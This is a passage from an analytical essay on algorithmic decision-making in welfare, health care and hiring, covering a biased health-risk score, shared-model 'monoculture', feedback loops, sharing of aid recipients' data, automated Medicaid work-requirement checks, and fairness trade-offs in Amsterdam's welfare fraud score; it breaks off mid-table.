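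The most thoroughly studied example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give very ill patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores from one widely used tool, and the data behind them, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

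The tool was supposed to find the patients who most needed care. Databases don't directly record how much care a patient needs, so the tool's makers used each patient's medical costs in the coming year as a proxy. Sicker people usually have higher costs, but Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including trouble with transport, competing demands from work and children, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system.

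Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other misses appointments because she can't easily leave work, and her care costs $7,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second woman the lower score, although she may need a nurse's help more.

The hospital automatically referred patients to the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

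That widely quoted figure assumes perfect knowledge of who would be ill, which no real tool has. The researchers also trained their own models. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. These results are a better guide to what a different proxy could achieve, and the Black share still nearly doubles.

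The tool did not use race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so anyone who checked only those two things would have found nothing wrong.

Optum, the company behind the tool, repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were meant to consider many things besides predicted cost, above all the doctor's expertise.

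The hospital's figures undermine that defence. Doctors there reviewed patients with scores in the top 45 percent and could enrol them, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent. Chance could easily explain so small a difference. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 29.2 percent.

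The study did not include hospitals that chose patients without using a score, and doctors there might have overlooked the same people. It therefore shows that one error affected a very large number of patients, but not that Black patients would have done better without the software.

### When organisations share a system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop.

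Suppose 1,000 people qualify for help from three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 10 percent of them. If the agencies make their mistakes independently, all three will refuse the same person in only one case on average (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a model and so make the same mistakes, all three will refuse the same 100 people.

| Agencies that refuse a person | People, with independent mistakes | People, with a shared model |
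|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

The agencies make 300 wrongful refusals whether or not they share a model. Sharing one reduces the number of people wrongly refused from 271 to 100, but all 100 lose food aid, cash and health insurance. Someone who loses all three is usually much more than three times as badly off as someone who loses one.

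Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this "systemic exclusion". According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they argue that such exclusion is unfair at scale even if the shared system is accurate overall. The paper also reports that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies, used the same résumé-screening service.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect:

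homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

In the example above, the shared model scores 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100, while independent agencies score 1. The researchers then trained three models on US census data to predict whether people had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version they trained all three on the same people's records, and in the other they trained each on different people from the same survey. Error rates were almost the same in both versions, but the models that shared data generally failed the same individuals more often.

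The effect was much weaker when the researchers compared racial groups instead of individuals. An auditor who compared only average error rates by race could therefore miss people whom every system had failed.

Sharing did not always have this effect. In one set of experiments, some models started from the same large image model while others were trained from scratch. The researchers expected the shared starting point to make models fail the same people more often, but this happened most often among the models trained from scratch.

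Commercial products from different companies also tend to fail in the same cases. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared speech-recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google on 2,000 recordings. The systems got 22, 26 and 47 percent of them wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. Some recordings may have been harder than others, and the comparison deliberately did not adjust for this.

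Human experts can also make the same mistakes. When Toups and colleagues studied the diagnosis of skin conditions, dermatologists agreed with each other, rightly or wrongly, more than the AI models did. But only the models' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin.

Evidence from real decisions is scarce because researchers must follow the same person across organisations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) is the first study to do this with hiring algorithms. In its data, 42 models from one vendor, pymetrics, each screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten.

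That figure is hard to interpret without the rejection rates. If applicants had faced an independent 50 percent chance of rejection at each position, only 0.1 percent would have been rejected from all ten. If the chance had been 72 or 73 percent, about 4 percent would have been rejected from all ten by chance alone. The study did find that the outcomes differed systematically from what independent decisions would have produced.

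Language models may spread the problem further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' mistakes are strongly correlated, so an employer who switches to another company's model may still reject the same applicants. All 19 models in Törnberg's dialect test were biased against African American English, so a second model may not correct the first one's bias against an applicant who writes that way.

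### Does sharing exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing changes which ten. When employers share a ranking, the candidate ranked second moves to the top of the list once the first employer has hired the candidate ranked first.

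Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result is different if employers hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people then get jobs when the algorithms differ, because each person has several chances to pass. They treat this as a special case, since it assumes that employers can create extra jobs.

The reply is convincing for jobs and housing but much weaker for the programmes that Indiana automated. Los Angeles has a limited number of subsidised homes, so a shared questionnaire cannot change how many people remain homeless. Means-tested benefits usually have no such limit. Food stamps and Medicaid are supposed to go to everyone who qualifies, and a family that gets them doesn't take them from another.

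Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two employers can also end up with worse staff by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the ones they would otherwise use. Suppose the shared algorithm mistakenly ranks a weak candidate second. Whichever employer chooses second will hire her, though it might have found someone better with its own ranking. Peng and Garg (2023), however, find in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that sharing an algorithm gets more applicants into their first-choice job. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications. Hedden and Raghavan point out that these people tend to be wealthier.

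No study has measured systemic exclusion across welfare agencies. Indiana offers a partial test, because IBM's system handled food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid together, and a family could in principle have lost all three over one missing document. But among people who had received all three, Wu and Meyer found a far larger fall in cash aid than in Medicaid. So most people who lost cash aid because of the system seem to have kept Medicaid.

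### More records, higher scores

Many risk scores use logistic regression, the method behind the French benefit score. Here is an invented example for child protection, in which the only input is the number of public-service records a family has:

log-odds = −3 + 0.5 × number of records

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

| Public-service records | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 7.6% |
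| 2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 18.2% |
| 4 | 26.9% |

Suppose two families are identical in everything that affects their children's safety. One has used a public clinic, a county drug-treatment service, food aid and a shelter. The other paid a private doctor and a private therapist, and stayed with relatives when it needed somewhere to live. The first family scores 26.9 percent and the second 4.7 percent. If the county investigates every family that scores above 20 percent, it will investigate only the first.

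The model's weight of 0.5 could have two explanations. Families with more records may be at higher risk on average, in which case the scores are right for the group but wrong for this family. Or officials may notice more problems in families they already see often, in which case the weight partly measures how closely they were watching. The data alone are usually not enough to tell which explanation is right, because both produce the same pattern.

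The gap between the two families' scores grows with each database an agency links. A county that linked only its clinic records would give the two families scores of 7.6 and 4.7 percent. Each additional public database can raise the score of the family that uses public services but leaves the other family's score unchanged.

Linking data in this way is common. Amnesty International says governments often train risk scores on administrative records they already hold, because those are convenient, rather than collecting data suited to the question. Amnesty campaigns against these systems, but its description fits Allegheny County's data warehouse.

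Having too few records can be just as harmful when a high score brings help. The patients in the health-care study lost out because they had received less care, so the tool had less spending to count. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that the same problem affects poor, rural and less educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. A poor family can therefore look riskier than it is to a child-protection agency, which sees all its public records, and healthier than it is to a hospital, which sees few bills.

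### When decisions create the data

Eubanks suspected that both the Allegheny score and the Los Angeles questionnaire produced feedback loops, but she did not measure them. A simple model shows when a loop preserves a disparity and when it enlarges one.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 checks a year in two districts of equal size, North and South. In both, 10 percent of claims contain an error. Because of an old suspicion about North, the agency makes 600 checks there and 400 in South. It finds 60 errors in North and 40 in South.

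If the agency now divides its checks in proportion to the errors it found, it will again send 600 to North and 400 to South, and find 60 and 40 errors. The imbalance will stay the same, and each year's figures will seem to confirm the old suspicion. If the agency instead sends every check to the district with more recorded errors, it will make all 1,000 in North the next year. It will find 100 errors there and none in South, because it no longer checks there.

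Even the proportional rule becomes unstable if the true rates differ slightly. Suppose the agency starts with 500 checks in each district, and 11 percent of claims in North and 10 percent in South contain an error. Each year, the ratio of North's checks to South's grows by a tenth. North gets 72 percent of the checks after ten years and about 92 percent after 25.

The agency could avoid this by dividing the number of errors it found by the number of checks it made. In the first example, that gives 60 out of 600 and 40 out of 400, both 10 percent. The loop depends on mistaking the number of recorded errors for the error rate, which is easy to do when a database records the errors but not the checks that found none.

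Most research on such loops is about policing. Obermeyer and colleagues, citing Kristian Lum and William Isaac, note that algorithms meant to predict crime actually predict recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch. In 2016 Lum and Isaac ran a policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police mainly to areas where they had already recorded many drug crimes, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that the loop could eventually draw nearly all patrols to one area because of a small difference in crime rates.

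These are simulations and proofs, and real agencies do not follow a score so mechanically. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations stayed about the same or narrowed after the county introduced the score, whereas a strong feedback loop would have widened it. But the main study covered only about three years with the tool, and screeners often overrode the score. A loop could still develop slowly, especially if the county retrained the model on families it had investigated because of earlier scores.

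The feedback loop is also plausible in search, but nobody outside Google appears to have measured how much clicks on the top results contributed to the results pages that Noble saved.

### Information that outlasts its purpose

A family applying for cash aid has to tell the state who lives in the household, what they earn and often their immigration status. The family gives this information only to get aid, but the state keeps it in a form that other officials can easily copy and search.

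On 3 August 2026, more than 20 states and the District of Columbia sued the Trump administration over a rule on TANF cash aid. The states said the rule would let the federal agency in charge of TANF share recipients' immigration status, Social Security numbers and other details with the rest of the government and possibly with private organisations, as Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions*. The administration has been examining TANF and other public programmes for possible fraud.

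On 28 September, the judge refused the states' request to block the policy while the case continued, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *TANF Data Sharing Threat* (2026). In a separate case by non-profit organisations, a federal judge in New York also declined to stop the government from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, which handles immigration enforcement. The judge found that the organisations had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, as Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports.

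Neither ruling settles whether the sharing is lawful, but the reasoning in New York shows why this kind of harm is hard to prevent in court. It is hard to prove that an agency will misuse records before it has received them, and a judge cannot make officials forget what they have already read.

The risk grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy and the length of time they keep it. Take the 168 organisations with access to the Los Angeles questionnaire answers, and suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking or misusing the answers in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is:

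1 − 0.999^168 = 15.5%

Over five years it rises to about 57 percent. If only ten organisations had access, the figures would be about 1 and 5 percent.

Data sharing can also cause harm without any misuse. A mother whose children are American citizens may decide not to apply for aid they are entitled to, because applying would reveal to the government that their father is in the country illegally. The court cases show that federal officials want wider access to such records, but not how many families have stopped applying.

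Sharing records also has legitimate uses. If one agency already holds proof of a family's income, another can use it instead of asking for payslips again, which would have helped Indiana's claimants. A state can share such data without giving immigration officers access to it, so the main question is who may use the records and for what.

### Is a fault in a large system easier to fix?

Hedden and Raghavan point out that relying on a single algorithm to determine who gets a job has an advantage, because an auditor who finds a disparity knows where to look for the cause. If 90 employers use 90 algorithms, the result depends on how all of them interact, and even on the order in which the employers hire.

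The health-care study is the best evidence for this argument. After confirming the bias, Optum worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to correct it. They kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but had the model predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. In Optum's national data, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut the excess to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction that a training course for thousands of doctors could not plausibly have achieved as quickly.

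However, the researchers found the fault only because they had the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. Companies usually keep such information secret, and welfare agencies often do too, as Amnesty found in Denmark.

The system's owner must also want to correct it. More than four years after the study came out, Obermeyer said in Senate testimony that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". A company can also fix one product and leave the same fault in another, as Google did when it corrected its search results but not its keyword tool.

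Ordinary improvements may also do little for the people who most need them. Toups and colleagues tracked commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022. When a system became more accurate, its competitors had also failed on 27 percent of the cases it originally got wrong, but on only about 10 percent of the cases it corrected. In one test, Amazon's software for judging whether a review was positive or negative corrected 303 mistakes in a year, none of them on reviews that both of its competitors had also misjudged.

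## Would the harm have happened without the software?

*How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, a review of Eubanks's book in Pacific Standard, says Mitch Daniels had opposed public assistance for decades before he hired IBM. The reviewer thought the contract all but required IBM to approve fewer applications, and called the computer system "window dressing" for austerity. If so, Indiana would probably have found another way to cut its welfare rolls, and the software made little difference.

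Eubanks partly agrees. At an event described in New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018), she said nothing inherent in automation made it oppress the poor. But as Stephanie Wykstra pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology's *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, Eubanks's book spends little time separating the effects of the technology from those of human decisions.

### Policy, management or automation?

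There are three competing explanations for the harm. Officials may have used automation to cut spending. They may have run a large project badly, with untrained staff and lost documents. Or automation itself may have done the harm, because software applies a rule rigidly and nobody handling the case can make an exception.

| Main cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| A policy of cutting spending | Similar losses where officials pursue the same policy with paper files and caseworkers |
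| Bad management | Losses that fade once staff fix the same system |
| Automation itself | Losses even where officials want to help and the system works as designed |

Wu and Meyer found that enrolment fell further in Indiana's automated counties than in the others. A statewide wish to cut spending cannot explain that difference, because all the counties had the same governor and eligibility rules. The gap in food stamp enrolment also mostly closed after the state brought back local caseworkers, while Daniels was still governor. But the automated counties got the new system and its bad management together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Policy may also explain why Indiana bought the system.

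### Computers in the welfare offices of the 1970s

Eubanks uses historical evidence to argue that policy and technology belong together. She says that court victories between 1968 and 1970 provoked a backlash. In *King v. Smith*, the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from using a mother's relationship with a man as a reason to refuse aid to her children. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it required states to offer a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments, which made it more expensive to cut people off.

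Eubanks told Adler-Bell that the new computer tools were in place by 1971 and officials used them to detect fraud and tighten eligibility. In California, Governor Ronald Reagan's administration began using computers to check claimants' earnings in the same period. Eubanks thinks governments also wanted more control over caseworkers. In the 1960s, 8,000 caseworkers had gone on strike in New York City, partly to demand better treatment for claimants. Officials then watched caseworkers more closely and left them less discretion.

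The dates fit, but other changes could have reduced the rolls without computers. States were slow to raise their income limits during the high inflation of the 1970s, so fewer poor families qualified. The federal government also threatened to withhold money from states that overpaid claimants, but set no such penalty for wrongly refusing them. Caseworkers could protect their offices by demanding more paper documents, which required no computer. In 1984 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such methods "bureaucratic disentitlement".

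To measure the effect of computers, someone would have to compare welfare offices that adopted them early with similar offices that adopted them late. Nobody appears to have done this for the 1970s.

### Did caseworkers soften the rules?

A caseworker who knows that a claimant is in hospital can wait a week for a missing form, but software can do this only if its designers have provided for a delay. In *The Digital Poorhouse*, Eubanks (2018) describes this loss of discretion as part of a wider change. Forty years earlier, she writes, people made nearly all the decisions about who got a job, a mortgage or a government service. She told CityLab that removing the discretion of frontline staff could put bias "on hyperdrive".

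Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue, by contrast, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. People who discriminate may lie about it or not know they are doing it, so a court has trouble finding out why an employer or official turned someone down. With an algorithm, investigators can change one fact about an applicant, run it again and see whether the result changes. They can also check what outcome the designers told it to predict and which data they used. Records can also show whether an employee overrode the result.

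The argument depends on rules that require officials to store the data and let outsiders examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. They also accept that designers can introduce bias through their choices. Their best-known example of a benefit comes from New York, where they calculate that if judges followed an algorithm's risk predictions, the courts could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people before trial with no rise in crime.

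The history of welfare supports their distrust of discretion. Caseworkers carried out the raids on women's homes that the welfare-rights movement fought in court, so the movement was partly a campaign against caseworkers' power. For *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Sanford Schram and colleagues gave Florida welfare case managers descriptions of invented clients. A record of past trouble made the managers more likely to recommend cutting the benefits of Black and Latina clients, but not those of white clients. The state's records showed a consistent difference between Black and white clients, but mixed results for Latinas.

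Eubanks acknowledges that caseworkers can be biased, but she argues that treating people as unknowable and machines as transparent abandons the effort to help people recognise their prejudices. Tushnet, in her review for Jotwell, found this argument appealing but was not sure it was convincing in the world as it is. She added that only experts can use an algorithm's transparency, and everyone else has to trust their explanations.

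Kleinberg and his co-authors have the better argument about risk scores. Researchers found the fault in the health-care tool that used cost as a proxy for illness because they could examine its data. No comparable record exists of a doctor's reasoning. The Colorado trial also suggests that people and scores can correct each other, and Amsterdam has compared its score with its caseworkers' choices.

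Their argument is much less useful for Indiana, where the rules were already public and the system lost people's documents. Nobody needed to test an algorithm to discover the losses, and a caseworker with some discretion could have fixed many of the cases. Inspecting software also won't reveal discrimination in the law it applies. Tushnet notes Eubanks's point that states with larger Black populations have tougher welfare rules and penalise more claimants. Software could apply each state's rules perfectly and still treat Black Americans worse on average.

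### Software that enrols people

Evidence from Massachusetts suggests that automation itself does not cause the harm, because it helped people when officials used it to include them. Until 2010, the state automatically enrolled low-income residents who qualified for free health insurance, choosing an insurer for anyone who had not picked one. After it stopped, people who had not picked an insurer had to take one more step to get covered. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that enrolment fell by 33 percent, and that the people who missed out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

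Medicaid has a similar procedure for renewals. States must first check the data they already have, such as wage records, and renew coverage without sending a form to anyone whose eligibility they can confirm. According to KFF, a health-policy research organisation, fifteen states use income that the food stamp programme has already verified to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage.

In 2023 this helpful system failed in many states at once. For three years during the pandemic, states had kept almost everyone on Medicaid in return for extra federal money. When they resumed eligibility checks, some of their software checked by household instead of by person, even though children qualify at higher family incomes than their parents do.

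A mother's pay might have risen above the limit for adults but stayed well below the limit for her two children. The state's data were enough to renew the children's coverage, but when faulty software could not renew the mother's, it sent the whole family a form and ended everyone's coverage if she did not return it. She might have ignored the form because she knew she no longer qualified.

That September, federal officials announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had made this kind of mistake. They ordered the states to stop and to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children. Bad programming explains the error better than a wish to cut spending does, because federal policy had required the states to keep these people covered. But the error did so much damage only because the states ended people's coverage when a form wasn't returned.

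### Arkansas's reporting rule

In Arkansas, a policy caused similar losses even though some of the automation worked. In June 2018 the state began requiring some adults on Medicaid, at first those aged 30 to 49, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The state used existing data to excuse about two-thirds of them from reporting. The rest had to log in to a website every month and enter their hours or claim an exemption. The site closed each night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and until December nobody could report by phone. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage until the next year.

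More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of the year. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people in Arkansas and three other states for a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They estimated that more than 95 percent of the people the rule covered already met it or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about it. In Arkansas, the share of the age group without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent between 2016 and 2018, and employment did not increase. A federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

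The website made reporting harder, but people who did not know about the rule would also have failed to file a monthly paper form. Without the requirement, none of them would have had to report anything. The policy was therefore the main cause of the harm in Arkansas, while the data checks protected most people from the requirement.

### Automating the new federal work requirement

In 2025 Congress applied a similar requirement to most of the country. About 20 million adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, which most states adopted, will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering unless they are exempt. States must check them twice a year instead of once. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must give the person 30 days to prove it, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

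States had until 1 January 2027 to start enforcing Medicaid work requirements, but on 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered them a grace period until the end of June. States can use it to test their systems without refusing or removing people for failing to comply (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). They have until 11 December to decide whether to take it (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). About a dozen have said they will, but Iowa, which was due to start on 1 December, declined (ABC News, 2026, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*). Democrats want to repeal the requirement when they take control of Congress in January, though President Trump could veto a repeal.

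Nebraska started first, in May. Its software looks for an income of at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Better-paid workers can meet this threshold in fewer hours, since someone on $15 an hour reaches $580 in less than 39. The software also searches medical records for signs that someone is too ill to work, such as a cancer diagnosis and a recent hospital stay. Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the state could confirm about 74 percent of people without asking them for anything.

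Being in that group mattered a great deal in the early results. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that, of the 2,449 people whose coverage the state renewed because they met the requirement, 97 percent had enough income. Only about 70 people qualified in another way, such as by studying or volunteering, which a wage database would not show.

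At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it by the time of these figures. Among those who lost it at renewal, 92 percent had not supplied information the state requested. Georgetown's Joan Alker concludes that red tape, not failure to work, caused the vast majority of the losses. The Arkansas survey makes this likely, but we cannot know from an unanswered letter whether the person was working. Some people may not have replied because they knew they did not qualify. People also lost Medicaid over paperwork at renewal before there was any work requirement.

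Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained. *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports that the Health Center Association of Nebraska, which usually enrols about 15 people a month, enrolled none in May.

State officials call the rollout very successful and point out in NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) that 93 percent of existing enrollees kept their coverage. But people now face two checks a year. If 7 percent lost coverage each time, 13.5 percent would lose it within a year (1 − 0.93²). The actual share could be lower, because people who pass the first check may find the second easier.

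NPR also describes Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with kidney cancer and lung disease. A hospital told him he had lost Medicaid, and a call-centre worker said he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests. Gonshorowski plans to judge the system partly by how many people appeal, but someone this ill may not have the energy to appeal, so a low number could mean either that the state made few mistakes or that people gave up.

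Other states may be able to confirm fewer people automatically. Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) reports that in October, Louisiana still did not know how to verify who was in school, and Missouri had no automatic way to identify people too ill to work. CBS News reports that six states planned to use AI to process documents and match data. According to CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicaid nationally, federal officials have offered $200 million in grants, and technology companies have promised more than $600 million in support.

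The same 2025 law tightened the work requirement for food stamps, and participation fell by 14 percent, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their struggle to carry out the new rules. All states faced the same law, so Arizona's much larger drop suggests that bad management can greatly increase a policy's effect.

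### What automation adds

Automation makes processes faster, which helps or harms people depending on what the software does. Nebraska can renew benefits for thousands of people without a form, and Australia could send as many debt notices in a week as its staff had once handled in a year.

Software also makes refusing people cheaper. When a caseworker has to meet a family, look for a lost document and explain a refusal in person, each refusal takes staff time. Software can send the letter at almost no cost, and the claimant then has to find any mistake. Nebraska budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out the Medicaid changes, but its governor said the state would not add staff for the work requirement. Claimants and the clinics that help them therefore have to resolve most of the difficult cases.

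The most important choice is what to do when the software cannot confirm that someone qualifies. Suppose 1,000 people are due for renewal and the data confirm that 740 of them qualify, as in Nebraska. The other 260 include 200 people who qualify, half of whom send proof in time. The remaining 60 do not qualify, and none of them reply.

| If someone doesn't reply, the state | Eligible people who lose coverage | Ineligible people who keep it |
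|---|---|---|
| Ends coverage | 100 | 0 |
| Continues coverage | 0 | 60 |

The software and its accuracy are the same in both rows. Under the first rule, eligible people lose their health insurance because data are missing. Under the second, the state pays to insure 60 ineligible people. Legislators and officials choose between these rules, and the software applies their choice to everyone.

A state can also accept people's own declarations, so that fewer of them have to find documents. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), 29 of 43 states planned to do this. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the federal rule issued in June generally lets people use a declaration only once while they remain continuously enrolled, after which they need documents.

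Officials can also let software approve people and leave denials to staff. Gonshorowski says Nebraska reviews every denial several times before sending it. These reviews can catch a mistake in the state's records, but not a letter that went to an old address. Michigan's automatic fraud findings had no such safeguard.

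## Can a risk score for welfare claimants be made fair?

Suppose a benefits agency uses a risk score to check two groups of 1,000 claimants. In the first group, 100 people have an error in their claims, and in the second, 200 do. The score flags 60 percent of the people with errors in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group have an error. By these two measures, it treats the groups alike.

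In the first group, it correctly flags 60 people and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 whose claims contain no error, a false positive rate of 6.7 percent. In the second group, it correctly flags 120 people and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 whose claims contain no error, a rate of 15 percent. A claimant who has made no errors is therefore more than twice as likely to be investigated if she is in the second group.

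### Why fairness measures conflict

A better programmer could not have avoided this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links the measures:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share of errors found

Here p is the share of the group with an error, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. If p differs between two groups, the agency can equalize any two of the three measures (precision, the share of errors found and the false positive rate), but not all three. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the group with 100 errors and the second is for the group with 200.

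| What the agency makes equal | Errors found | Flags that are correct | Error-free people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found and precision | 60%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 6.7%, 15% |
| Errors found and false positive rate | 60%, 60% | 50%, 69% | 6.7%, 6.7% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 60%, 27% | 50%, 50% | 6.7%, 6.7% |

The agency could reach the second row only with a more accurate score for the second group than it has. It could reach the third row by randomly ignoring more than half of its flags in that group, but it would then miss 147 errors there instead of 80.

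Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because Black defendants in the data reoffended at a higher rate (51 percent) than white defendants (39 percent).

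In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent in each group should have the outcome. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in both groups. The proof applies to human decisions too, so an agency cannot avoid the problem by returning to caseworkers.

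However, the conflict can be small. If the two groups had 100 and 110 errors instead of 100 and 200, the false positive rates would be 6.7 and 7.4 percent, a difference few people would consider scandalous. If an agency has investigated one group more thoroughly, it may also be wrong about how much the groups differ. It can check this by investigating people at random, as France's family-benefits fund did before it built its latest score.

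### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of everyone who applied for welfare. Later, caseworkers picked out suspicious applications and sent them to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit them unannounced. A city adviser says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a risk score that would replace the caseworkers' first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and reduce bias. With the childcare-benefits scandal in mind, they also hoped to show that a Dutch government could do better.

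The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier applications and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows staff how much each fact adds to or subtracts from the score. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

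Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This was risky because caseworkers had decided whom to investigate, and the city admitted that the verdicts were partly subjective. The cases were also unusual in that more than half counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

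The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection officials approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a council member. After the council's first meetings with officials in autumn 2021, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The project's later manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree.

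In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

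The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated how the original model performed by several measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
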